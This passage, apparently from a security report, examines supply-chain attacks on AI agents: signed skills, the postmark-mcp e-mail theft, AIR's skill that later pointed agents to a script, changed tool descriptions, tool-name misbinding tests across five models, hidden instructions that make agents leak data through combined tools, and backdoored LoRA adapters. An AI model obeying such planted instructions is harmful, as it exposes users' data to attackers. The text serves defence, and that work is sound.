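The verification program's --ignore-unsigned-files option permits such additions, so the same folder passes and the agent can read the new file like any other. If the signed SKILL.md has a line such as "read all the policies in the references folder", the attacker has changed the agent's instructions without altering any signed file. NVIDIA recommends strict verification for production unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files.

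Users may be tempted to switch the option on because harmless additions also make the strict check fail. For example, running a skill's Python scripts can leave compiled files beside them. The shop can avoid most false alarms by verifying the installed folder before the agent first uses it and storing later output elsewhere.

The signature also protects an agent only if someone verifies it before installing the skill. NVIDIA asks users or their automated build systems to do this, and its instructions use a separate command-line program. An attacker could also supply a complete older release with a known fault. Its signature would still be valid, because a signature shows who signed the files, not whether a newer version has replaced them. To prevent this, the shop has to record which release it expects.

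NVIDIA states that signing does not prove a skill is safe. The signature also does not cover anything outside the skill's folder, such as an MCP server the skill uses or instructions it later fetches from the web.

### Planted, hijacked and cloned skills

Security companies have reported several large cases of skill misuse, and different checks apply to each. These companies also sell scanners and filters to stop such attacks. Their counts of affected agents and downloads are harder to confirm than their counts of skills, because outsiders can inspect a public skill but usually can't see who runs it.

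In an experiment, AIR published a malicious skill in a trusted marketplace. The skill became popular, and AIR says it gained control of more than 26,000 agents. No origin check would have stopped this, because the files came from their real author and nobody had altered them. Pinning the skill would have kept the malicious version in place. The only defence at installation was to examine what the skill did, as NVIDIA's scan and sandbox tests are meant to do.

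AIR also reports that attackers could exploit skills already in use, without planting anything new. It counted 925 skills hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, and put the number of affected agents at 134,000. An attacker can take over a repository by registering an account name that its author has given up, as in npm's trusted-publishing flaw. The marketplace entry then links to the attacker's files.

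A pin would have protected users from these takeovers, provided the client confirmed the commit. If the new owner's repository lacked the pinned commit, the installation would fail. If the new owner had copied the old history, the client would install the reviewed files. A client could also compare GitHub's permanent ID for the repository with the one it saw before, a check that npm omitted. A signature like NVIDIA's would work too, because the new owner wouldn't have the original publisher's key. A Sigstore signature would not help if the client compared only names.

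An attacker can copy a useful skill, perhaps add something harmful, and publish the clone from a new account without controlling anyone else's repository. One family of clones reached 1.7 million downloads, according to the security researchers who traced it. A large download count can make a clone look established, though automated installations can inflate the figure.

Pins and permanent repository numbers don't reveal the clone, because it has a consistent history of its own. A signature would expose it only if the shop had decided in advance which publisher it wanted. A marketplace can help users who don't know the original by searching for copies before it lists a skill. Matching digests reveal exact copies, but a copy with one word changed has a different digest, so the marketplace also needs to compare meaning, as NVIDIA's pipeline does to keep duplicates out of its catalogue. To use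 that comparison against clones, a marketplace would also have to establish which of two similar skills came first. It couldn't rely on the date in a skill's own files, because the author can type any date.

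## Tools whose instructions or behaviour change after approval

A recorded digest can pin the refund plugin's files, but some of what steers the shop's agent is outside those files. The company that runs the customer-database server can change its program or tool descriptions between calls. A skill can send the agent to a web page for further instructions, and whoever controls that page can rewrite it.

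An agent acts on the text it reads, so one new sentence in a tool description can have the effect of a software update, without an installation step at which the client could check the change. Ordinary programs also fetch data from the network, but a changed web page rarely alters what they do unless a programmer wrote them to run whatever they download.

Security researchers call it a rug pull when a provider alters a tool that users have already approved. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) explains why users seldom notice. A client typically asks for approval when it first encounters a tool, often stores the answer under the tool's name, and doesn't compare the full definition again before later calls. The provider can then change everything but the name without users being asked again.

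| What changes | Whether a digest recorded at approval reveals it |
| --- | --- |
| The files of a local server or a skill | Yes, if the client refuses files with a different digest |
| A remote server's tool names, descriptions or input fields | Yes, if the client computes a digest of each definition it receives |
| The program behind a remote server | No, unless the operator's hardware signs a report of the code it loaded |
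| A tool's replies | No, because replies are supposed to differ |
| A web page that a skill tells the agent to read | Only if somebody also recorded the page's digest |

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that companies use to send e-mail from their software. In September 2025 a developer using the name phanpak published an npm package called postmark-mcp, a local MCP server that let agents send mail through Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that exposed the package, the developer copied the code from Postmark's GitHub repository, and the first 15 versions did only what the package was supposed to do. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every message, and the agent had no way to see the extra recipient.

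ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's upload to September 15 and the harmful version to September 17, so users had about two days to come to trust it. These dates don't fit Koi's account of a respected engineer who betrayed users after a long period of good service.

Koi's estimate of the damage is also shaky. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth of them led to active use, and arrived at 300 organizations and between 3,000 and 15,000 stolen e-mails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. Mirrors and security scanners download new npm releases automatically, and 16 releases in quick succession would have led to many such downloads, so the real number of victims may be much lower.

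Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25, eight days after the harmful release. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, followed a day later. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

Whether provenance would have helped depends on what the user compared. Nobody had stolen an account or broken into a build service, so version 1.0.16 would have passed a check that each release came from the same publisher as the last. If phanpak had signed every release and built each one on GitHub, the harmful version would still have had a valid signature and an accurate build record.

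A user who checked who published the first version could have found that it wasn't Postmark. Postmark's *Security Alert* calls the package an impersonation and states that the company had not published its MCP server on npm. A GitHub build record would have named a repository that phanpak controlled. The official MCP Registry's rules would also have prevented phanpak from listing the package under Postmark's web domain. These checks only work for someone who has already decided that the publisher should be Postmark, and the package's name encouraged people to assume that it was.

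Pinning the package's digest would have helped even users who trusted phanpak. An organisation that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept it until someone reviewed the next version, and the reviewer would have found a single new line. The Hacker News describes the package as otherwise a replica of Postmark's, so comparing it with Postmark's repository would have exposed the same line.

### AIR's test skill

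AIR's experiment in June 2026 showed that a skill can turn harmful without any change to its files. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill named brand-landingpage for building a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR proposed it to a marketplace repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users often read as a sign of quality. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it then appeared under the whole repository's star count. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

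The skill directed the agent to a web address for documentation on installing Stitch's development kit, and contained no setup instructions of its own. AIR owned the address, which resembled Stitch's and at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA marked the skill's folder safe, as did every other scanner AIR tried. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's e-mail address to AIR, which is how AIR arrived at its figure of about 26,000 agents.

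Nobody outside AIR has confirmed that figure, but the method is credible. Three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past Cisco's scanner and several others, and concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until a scanner accepts it. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after review.

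Every provenance record for this skill would have been accurate. The folder's digest, signature and pinned commit would all have passed verification before and after AIR switched the page. A check of the publisher would have shown that the skill didn't come from Google, but outsiders write many legitimate skills for other companies' products.

Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* relays AIR's conclusion that a skill's effective content includes the web pages it refers to. An author can make the signature cover those pages by copying them into the skill's folder. Listing each page's expected digest beside its address would also work, but the check would fail after any edit to the page, even a spelling correction. Copied documentation can still contain instructions to install a package, so those instructions have to name an exact version. A reviewer who finds a live link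 in a skill's instructions should treat the linked page's owner as one of the skill's authors.

### Proposals to sign tool definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP, called ETDI, that would make changes to a tool's definition visible. It works in four steps:

1. The provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions.
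2. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key before the user or the model sees the tool.
3. The user approves the tool, and the client stores the version number and the definition's digest.
4. When the client meets an updated definition, it compares the two. A new digest under an old version number suggests tampering, and the client asks for approval again. It also asks when the version number has gone up. If the number has gone down, the published pseudocode only logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy.

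Suppose the customer-database company adds a sentence to a tool's description, telling the agent to include the customer's card number in every query. The digest changes, so the client asks the shop to approve the tool again. Somebody there has to read the new text closely enough to find the sentence. Staff who see such a request for every corrected typo will soon approve them all without reading them.

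ETDI is weaker against changes to a tool's server code that leave its definition the same. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose provider rewrites the program on the server so that it searches the user's documents for financial data and uploads them. The tool keeps its name and version number. If its definition also stays the same, ETDI's signature check passes. The provider can include a digest of the tool's technical interface in the definition, but a program can start copying documents without changing its interface, and a dishonest provider has no reason to announce a new version. Stopping this tool would require enforced limits on what it can access, which ETDI offers as a separate layer.

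Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, sign each request to a tool instead of the tool's definition. When the shop's agent wants to look up a customer, the shop's software writes a manifest with three parts:

```
manifest = (what the user asked for, tool and permissions to use, time)
```

The software checks the manifest against the shop's policies, signs its digest with a protected key and verifies the signature just before the call. It then adds the accepted manifest to a log built as a Merkle tree. Requests that an intruder alters on the way to the tool or resends later fail the check. In Jamshidi and colleagues' tests on synthetic requests, the full system accepted 0.8% of invalid manifests, compared with 18.7% with signing switched off. The paper's table of settings still contains placeholders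 such as "Specify number of independent runs", so nobody else could repeat the tests exactly.

This design can't detect a rug pull, because the customer-database company signs nothing and the shop's signed request remains valid even if the tool that receives it has become harmful.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, come closest to a build record for a tool. In their design, each server publishes a tool attestation record:

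```
record = signature by the server's key over
         H(definition), version, time, H(dependencies)
```

Before every call, the client verifies the signature, compares the definition's digest with the approved one and confirms that the version number hasn't gone backwards. It also compares the dependency digest with a list of known good ones. Acharya and Gupta estimate that this takes less than two milliseconds.

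Checking before every call leaves less time for a change to go unnoticed, but it can't guarantee that a remote server runs the approved tool. Fetching a definition and calling a tool are separate requests, so a dishonest operator can return the approved definition and then run something else. The shop also can't inspect the remote server's dependencies, so it has to trust the operator's digest of them. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that a signature can show that a definition is unchanged, but not that the tool still behaves as described.

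Their design also logs all attestation records, which would help expose an operator who shows one definition to security reviewers and a harmful one to selected customers. The shop can't detect this alone. If clients refused any definition whose record wasn't in the log, the operator would have to leave evidence of both. Investigators could also establish later when a description changed. But each record holds only a digest of the definition, so readers of the log would learn that the text had changed without seeing the new text, unless the operator also had to publish it.

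| | ETDI | Signed manifests | Tool attestation record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the signature covers | The tool's definition, version and permissions | One request to a tool | Digests of the definition and dependencies, with version and time |
| Who signs | The tool's provider | The organization running the agent | The tool's server |
| When the client checks | On first meeting a tool and on updates | Before every call | Before every call |
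| What the log holds | No log | Accepted requests | All attestation records |
| How far it has got | A demonstration in a modified copy of MCP's Python software kit | A prototype with synthetic tests | A design that nobody has implemented |

MCP requires none of the three. Acharya and Gupta note that the protocol doesn't require servers to keep definitions unchanged, and they ask its maintainers to make signed definitions mandatory. Bhatt and colleagues list adoption by tool providers and client makers among ETDI's main challenges.

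Signed definitions would not have stopped postmark-mcp. The harmful release added a line of code and, according to Koi, changed nothing else, so the definition would have matched the approved one. For a local server, a digest of the whole package is a better check. Signed definitions are most useful for remote servers, where the shop has no package to compare.

### Choosing between two signed tools

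An agent connected to several servers gets one combined list of tools, and the model chooses from it by reading their names and descriptions. MCP requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) measures how easily an attacker can exploit this. The attacker runs another server that the client can see, and doesn't break into anything. The paper uses the term "tool-provider misbinding" for a request meant for one provider that goes to another provider's tool.

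The legitimate server in their experiment offered a tool named data_fetch_and_store, which fetched a dataset and saved it. The attacker's tool varied in three ways:

- Its name was either unrelated or identical.
- Its description was unrelated, copied word for word, or a similar text with added claims such as official approval.
- Its input fields were either compatible or incompatible with the request.

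This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. For each one, Anbiaee and colleagues sent ten differently worded requests to five models, five times each, for 50 trials per model. Half the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Each cell below gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, then the percentage in which it asked for clarification.

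| Name, description, input fields | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Qwen3.7 Max (Alibaba) | DeepSeek V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated, copied, compatible | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 0 |
| Unrelated, "approved", compatible | 4 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 42 / 56 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| Identical, unrelated, incompatible | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
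| Identical, unrelated, compatible | 12 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 60 / 22 | 40 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Identical, copied, incompatible | 0 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Identical, copied, compatible | 100 / 0 | 6 / 94 | 84 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Identical, "approved", incompatible | 4 / 0 | 0 / 24 | 2 / 52 | 18 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Identical, "approved", compatible | 96 / 0 | 26 / 74 | 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

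In the other four combinations, every model chose the legitimate tool every time.

An identical name did little harm by itself. The attack worked best when the name, description and input fields all matched. When the name and description matched, making the input fields compatible raised the average rate at which models chose the attacker's tool from 0% to 78%. Even when the attacker's tool had a different name, claims of approval and compatible input fields were enough for four of the five models to choose it at least some of the time. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that combination with five unrelated names, DeepSeek V3 chose the attacker's tool in about 70% of trials.

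A model choosing at random between two tools with the same name and description would pick the attacker's half the time. Rates of 100% suggest that something besides the wording mattered, such as the order of the list or the way the client handled duplicate names. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to other clients, and the experiment covered only one task. Adding attacker tools had mixed effects. When these tools had an identical name, an unrelated description and compatible fields, going from one to ten raised Qwen3.7 Max's rate from 40% to 100% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 28% to 0%.

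Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which tool to use when the two looked alike. That is safer than guessing, but an agent working overnight has nobody to ask, and a person who sees two identical names and descriptions has no better basis for choosing than the model does.

Signatures don't solve this problem, because the attacker can sign too. If both servers sign their definitions, the client finds two valid signatures and passes both tools to the model, which still chooses by name and description. ETDI lets a client hide tools signed with untrusted keys, but this doesn't help once the user has approved the attacker's server for another purpose. Adding the provider's name to the description wouldn't be enough either, since an attacker can write anything there.

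The client has to enforce the choice outside the model. The shop could record that customer lookups must go to one provider, and the client would then withhold competing tools or block calls to them. A signature then becomes useful because it shows which tools belong to the chosen provider. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend this kind of binding, though their experiment measured only the weakness. Skills need something similar. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that skill names have no namespace, so a malicious skill can take the name of a legitimate one.

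### Approved tools that are harmful together

Two tools can be genuine, unchanged and correctly chosen, and still do damage in combination. Acharya and Gupta give the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends e-mail. Suppose the shop adds an e-mail server to its agent. Only the customer-database server can read customers' addresses, and only the e-mail server can send messages to strangers. If a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, the agent can fetch the list with one server and send it with the other, even though both providers are honest and every digest and signature is correct.

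An approval can go out of date without any change to the approved tool. A shop might approve a database server in March, when its agent has no way to send messages, and add an e-mail server in June. The March review then no longer describes what the agent can do with customer data. Provenance records don't cover this risk because they describe artifacts one at a time. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of about 177,000 MCP tools in which the share that can change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A newly added tool is therefore increasingly likely to be able to act on what the others read.

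Acharya and Gupta propose a rule for every ordered pair of tools:

```
rule(earlier tool, later tool) = allow, deny or audit
```

An agent with 30 tools has 900 such pairs, counting a tool followed by itself. Many pairs are also harmful only sometimes. The shop wants its agent to look up a customer and then write to that customer. A rule that forbids e-mail after a lookup stops both the leak and the ordinary reply.

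Another part of their design labels each piece of data with its origin and lets the agent pass it only to servers cleared for that kind of data. This would keep customer records away from an unrelated weather service. It wouldn't stop the e-mail leak, because the shop has to clear the e-mail server for customer addresses. Labels are also hard to maintain once a model has rewritten the data, and Acharya and Gupta concede that detailed tracking through a model is intractable. The software would have to treat everything the agent writes after a lookup as confidential, or risk missing a leak.

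The policy checks that Bhatt and colleagues add to ETDI come closer to what the shop needs, because they cover the target of each call as well as the tool. The shop could allow e-mail only to the address on file for the customer who wrote in. Somebody has to write and maintain such a rule for every sensitive action, and each check adds a delay.

Nobody has a general way to prove that tools which are safe separately remain safe together, and Acharya and Gupta list this as an open problem. The shop can at least detect when the combination changes by recording one digest over the complete list of approved tool definitions, much as a signed skill has one signature over all its files. It can then review the whole set again whenever someone adds or alters a tool.

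## Signing weights and adapters, and what the signature leaves out

The shop can pin its adapter more firmly than a remote tool because the entire adapter is on the shop's disk. Since 2025, publishers have also had a common format for signing models and adapters. But an adapter does nothing until the shop's server combines it with a base model and several other parts, and the author's signature covers only the adapter's folder.

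### Signing a folder of weights

The format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which NVIDIA also uses for its skills. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as a standard for models of any size and file type. If the adapter's author uses the free model-signing program, signing goes as follows:

1. The program computes a digest of every file in the folder. By default it skips git's own files.
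2. It writes a list of the files' paths and digests:

```
README.md                   sha256:0c95...
adapter_config.json         sha256:41d0...
adapter_model.safetensors   sha256:b7e2...
```

3. It puts the list into an in-toto statement and signs the statement in a DSSE envelope, the same envelope that build records use.
4. It saves the envelope, with the certificate or key details needed to check it, as a separate file in Sigstore's bundle format. The model's own files stay as they were.

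According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program verifies a model by checking the signature, then recomputing the files' digests and comparing them with the signed list. The user has to specify whose signature to expect, because the program has no sensible default.

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, prefers to keep the signature in a separate file because putting it inside the model file would require changing every weight format.

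A publisher can leave files out of the list. Sigstore's *Releases* describes a change that records the ignored files in the signature so that the verifier can skip them automatically. This leaves the same gap as NVIDIA's option to ignore unsigned files, so the shop should check that its server doesn't load any of the ignored files.

A full model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the program can cut a large file into shards and compute their digests in parallel. With 1 GB shards, a 140 GB file has 140 digests, and the verifier has to cut the file in the same places to get the same digests. Reading the data takes most of the time. On a large server, hashing takes about a second for a small model and about half an hour for the largest open models. Signing adds less than a second.

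CoSAI suggests that other documents refer to the whole model by a root digest, a single digest computed from the complete list. PyPI's *rh model signing* describes a command in Red Hat's version of the program that prints one digest for a model folder.

### Choosing a key and a time to sign

OMS lets the publisher sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default. A company that uses Sigstore can watch the public log for models that a rogue employee signs in its name. It loses this public record if it uses its own keys or a private Sigstore service.

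CoSAI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. It advises users to verify the signature just before the server loads the model into memory. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) adds checks when a publisher uploads a model to a hub and when someone uses it to make another model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up the check on downloaded models by hand.

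In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that open models need such protection now because attackers already exploit their supply chain. They describe attackers who replace a model with malware, and models trained with a vulnerable program or poisoned data. They propose using Sigstore to sign models and to prove properties of the training data.

Signing deals well with a replaced model, but it does nothing about poisoned data that the publisher doesn't know about, because the publisher will sign the resulting model in good faith. Even for files this large, signing takes little time compared with training or even downloading the model. The signing tools are still changing, but a signature in a separate file is easy to replace later.

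### Adding claims about a model

CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (the model has this digest), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and other properties, such as a test score. Every claim includes its signer's identity. The user first decides whether to trust that signer for that kind of claim, then checks the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the user stops trusting the signer. This works better for a company with a reputation than for a new account.

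CoSAI also sets out three levels through which an organization can progress:

| Level | What signatures cover | What the shop could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files | The adapter's files are the ones its author signed. |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the models and other parts it came from | The adapter came from a particular signed base model. |
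| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | Detailed, machine-readable claims about development, properties and compliance | The author declares only training data that the shop's policy allows. |

An ordinary OMS signature reaches only the first level. Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section for annotations but say support will come later. CoSAI suggests that publishers could put a model card in that section.

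In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, GitHub user ralphbean proposes keeping build records, component lists and scan results as separate signed statements, outside the files that the model signature covers. If a hub instead kept all these statements in one growing file that the signature covered, adding a scan result would invalidate the signature. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean connects the statements by giving each one the model's root digest as its subject.

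Separate statements are the better design, because test results often arrive after release and from people other than the publisher. However, someone who redistributes the model can quietly drop an unfavourable statement. The shop can refuse any model that lacks a required statement, such as a test report from a named laboratory, but it can't require a warning that it doesn't know exists.

### How an adapter changes a model

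Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. A LoRA adapter leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

```
W' = W + (α/r)BA
```

B and A are two thin matrices that the adapter's author trained. The rank r is their shared narrow dimension, and α is a number that sets the strength of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 contains:

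```
B:        4,096 × 16    =     65,536 numbers
A:        16 × 4,096    =     65,536 numbers
adapter:  B and A       =    131,072 numbers
W:        4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
```

The adapter therefore has less than 1% as many numbers as the matrix it changes, which makes it easy to share. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that users often deploy one after only a quick check. It also shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a hidden behaviour in an adapter despite its small size.

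The formula also shows why nobody can judge an adapter alone. Suppose, as a simplification, that the shop's agent gives each possible action a score and takes the one with the highest. It scores "ask a person" at 3.0, and BA adds 1.5 to the score for "issue a refund":

| Base model's refund score | α/r | Refund score with the adapter | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5 | Asks a person |
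| 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.0 | Issues a refund |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5 | Issues a refund |

B and A are the same in all three rows, but a different scale or base model is enough to change what the agent does. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful adapters, likewise measures an adapter's effect by comparing the base model with and without it.

### What else the agent's behaviour depends on

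The shop's server combines at least six things before the agent can answer a customer:

| Part | What it does | How a change could hurt the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Supplies most of the weights | The adapter pushes a different model towards refunds. |
| Adapter | Corrects the base model | A replaced adapter approves fraudulent claims. |
| Scale | Sets the strength of the correction | A doubled scale makes the agent too generous. |
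| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbers the model reads | An altered table swaps the numbers for "approve" and "deny". |
| Prompt template | Arranges instructions and messages into the form the model expects | An added line tells the model to trust anyone who gives a certain code. |
| Quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory | Rounding changes borderline decisions. |

A signature on the adapter's weights file fixes none of the other five. If the author signs the whole folder, the signature also covers any tokenizer or template in it and the configuration file, which normally contains α and r. The server's operator can still override these settings. The configuration file usually identifies the base model by a name such as example-lab/base-8b, so the signature protects that name but not the files the server finds under it.

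A signature on the weights alone does not protect the template and other files around a model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would block the attack, but the paper finds that open model hubs rarely do this because developers treat templates as freely editable.

The adapter's author could add the base model's root digest to the signed folder, so that the shop's server would refuse to apply the adapter to any other base. The server would also reject a legitimate quantized copy of the right base model, because its bytes differ. The author would have to list each acceptable copy, or the shop would need evidence connecting the copy to the original.

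*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that modern systems may combine several models, adapters and templates at runtime. If these parts are combined only on the user's server, no publisher can sign the full combination, so the server's operator has to record it.

### When a model's name changes hands

The base model's name in the adapter's configuration file is also unreliable because a stranger can take it over. On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of its author's account name and a title. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that when someone deletes an account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old title.

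Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI still listed some models as verified after their authors' accounts had disappeared. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to them. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names an attacker could claim.

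Transferred models are harder to spot than deleted ones because no failure warns the shop. If example-lab moves its model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the shop's software keeps working. If example-lab later deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the redirect stops and the shop's next download comes from the attacker.

A signature check could have stopped the attack before the server loaded the model, because the attacker gets the name on Hugging Face but not the original publisher's private key. With Sigstore, the attacker would need the publisher's identity at another provider, since model-signing identifies people by their Google, GitHub or Microsoft logins. The check works only if the original publisher signed the model and the cloud service recorded which signer to expect.

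The identity must not be reusable either. If a hub issued identity tokens containing only the account name, the check would have the same flaw as npm's trusted publishing.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning each model to an exact commit or keeping a reviewed copy in the organization's own storage. Either measure protects a user whose model is unsigned. They also recommend searching source code, including default settings and comments, for model names that strangers could claim. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment, though an attacker who registers a name between scans might escape notice.

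Signatures are more useful than pins for an organization that wants updates, because the organization can accept any new release from the same signer. The first release after a legitimate change of owner will fail that check, so someone will have to verify the transfer.

### Merging, converting and quantizing

The digests and signatures from the base developer and the adapter author stop matching the file the shop runs when someone changes the model's form, even for a good reason. Merging an adapter into its base computes W' and saves it as a new set of weights, so B and A no longer exist as separate files. Converting a model to another file format changes its bytes even if every number stays the same. Quantizing also changes the numbers.

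CoSAI proposes that whoever makes the new version sign it and link it to its predecessors. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* why this isn't enough. The person who quantizes a model is usually not its developer, and a dishonest one can put a backdoor in the quantized file and still sign it validly. The signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the file is a faithful copy of the original.

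Someone could check a conversion by repeating it and comparing digests, as with a reproducible build. Quantization is much easier to repeat than training. Liu and Tsai found that the same program produced identical files every time on the same machine, but often produced different files on different machines.

They traced the difference to rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61. The exact product is 5.6088. If the machine rounds after each operation, the product becomes 5.61 and the result is 0. If it multiplies and subtracts in a single operation, it rounds only at the end and gets −0.0012. Such differences can change how the quantizer scales a block of weights, and so which numbers it stores.

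Liu and Tsai also examined 198 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization under Liu and Tsai's strict rules. This result was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the quantizer's compiler or processor. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198.

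Their trial with real files says more about what is missing. They took four repositories that published their source weights and chose two quantized files from each:

| What Liu and Tsai used | Files they reproduced on a standard PC processor |
| --- | --- |
| The details on the model card | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the exact number format of each block of weights and a compiler setting that controls rounding | 7 of 8 |

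With the same additions, 5 of the 8 files matched on an ARM processor. The file that matched on neither processor came from an older version of the quantizer, and they could not find the settings its publisher had used. The more predictable rounding had no measurable effect on quality in their test of one model, but as of September 2026, llama.cpp, the standard program for making GGUF files, did not use it by default.

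Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one input, the importance matrix. Many quantizers use this file of statistics to identify which weights need the most precision. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The entries typically differed by about 0.005%, but this changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore have to supply the matrix itself, along with its digest.

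Even a perfect match wouldn't prove the model is safe. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until somebody quantizes them. An honest quantizer will then produce a harmful model, and anyone who repeats the work will get the same one. The shop should run its safety tests on the quantized version it plans to use.

### A record that names every input

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of the source weights, settings, calibration data, software environment and other files. If the shop bought a ready-made model with the adapter already merged in, the record would also have to include the adapter and its scale:

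```
subject:
  support-8b-q4.gguf    sha256:c81f...
inputs:
  base model            root digest 6a02...
  adapter               root digest 93be...
  adapter scale         α = 32, r = 16
  tokenizer             sha256:77d4...
  prompt template       sha256:e510...
  importance matrix     sha256:28ac...
process:
  merge                 program, version, processor
  convert to GGUF       program, version
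  quantize              program, version, processor,
                        rounding setting, format of each block
signer:                 the company that made the file
```

With this record, the shop can check the developers' signatures on the base model and the adapter, although neither signature matches the final file. A rebuilder can repeat the process and publish the result in a transparency log, so the shop doesn't have to repeat it. Liu and Tsai reproduced conversions and quantizations but did not test merging. Merging also involves rounding, so a rebuilder may need the exact environment there too.

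SLSA's record format already has general fields that could hold all this, but Liu and Tsai say it needs an agreed profile that makes the relevant details mandatory. They also examined a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The draft records digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program, but not the calibration data. A rebuilder also can't work out from the program's digest how to make an equivalent program for another processor.

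The shop now applies its adapter when the server starts, so it has no merged file to describe. It can sign its own similar record, listing the digest of each part and the scale. The server would compare the parts with the record before accepting customer messages. If the shop also attaches its test results to the record, it can tell when a change of template or base model has made those tests out of date.

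### Lists of components

Many organizations already ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the parts in a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. A list for the shop's adapter could name its base model, training data and licence, and link to its model card.

Such a list declares what the parts are without showing that anyone used them, or how. Signing the list makes its author accountable for it, but an entry that reads "base model: example-lab/base-8b" may still be something the author typed from memory. A build record would instead contain the digest of the base model that the training service loaded, with that service's signature. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* adds that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX proves which site distributed an artifact.

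In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated CycloneDX lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used a program from OWASP, a software security organization. The program collects what the publisher has written and scores the list out of 100. The average score was 54. Every list had the basic fields that identify the model, and 73% included a licence, but only 39% named any dataset. On average, the lists contained about a fifth of the model-card information that the program looks for, such as limitations and safety risks.

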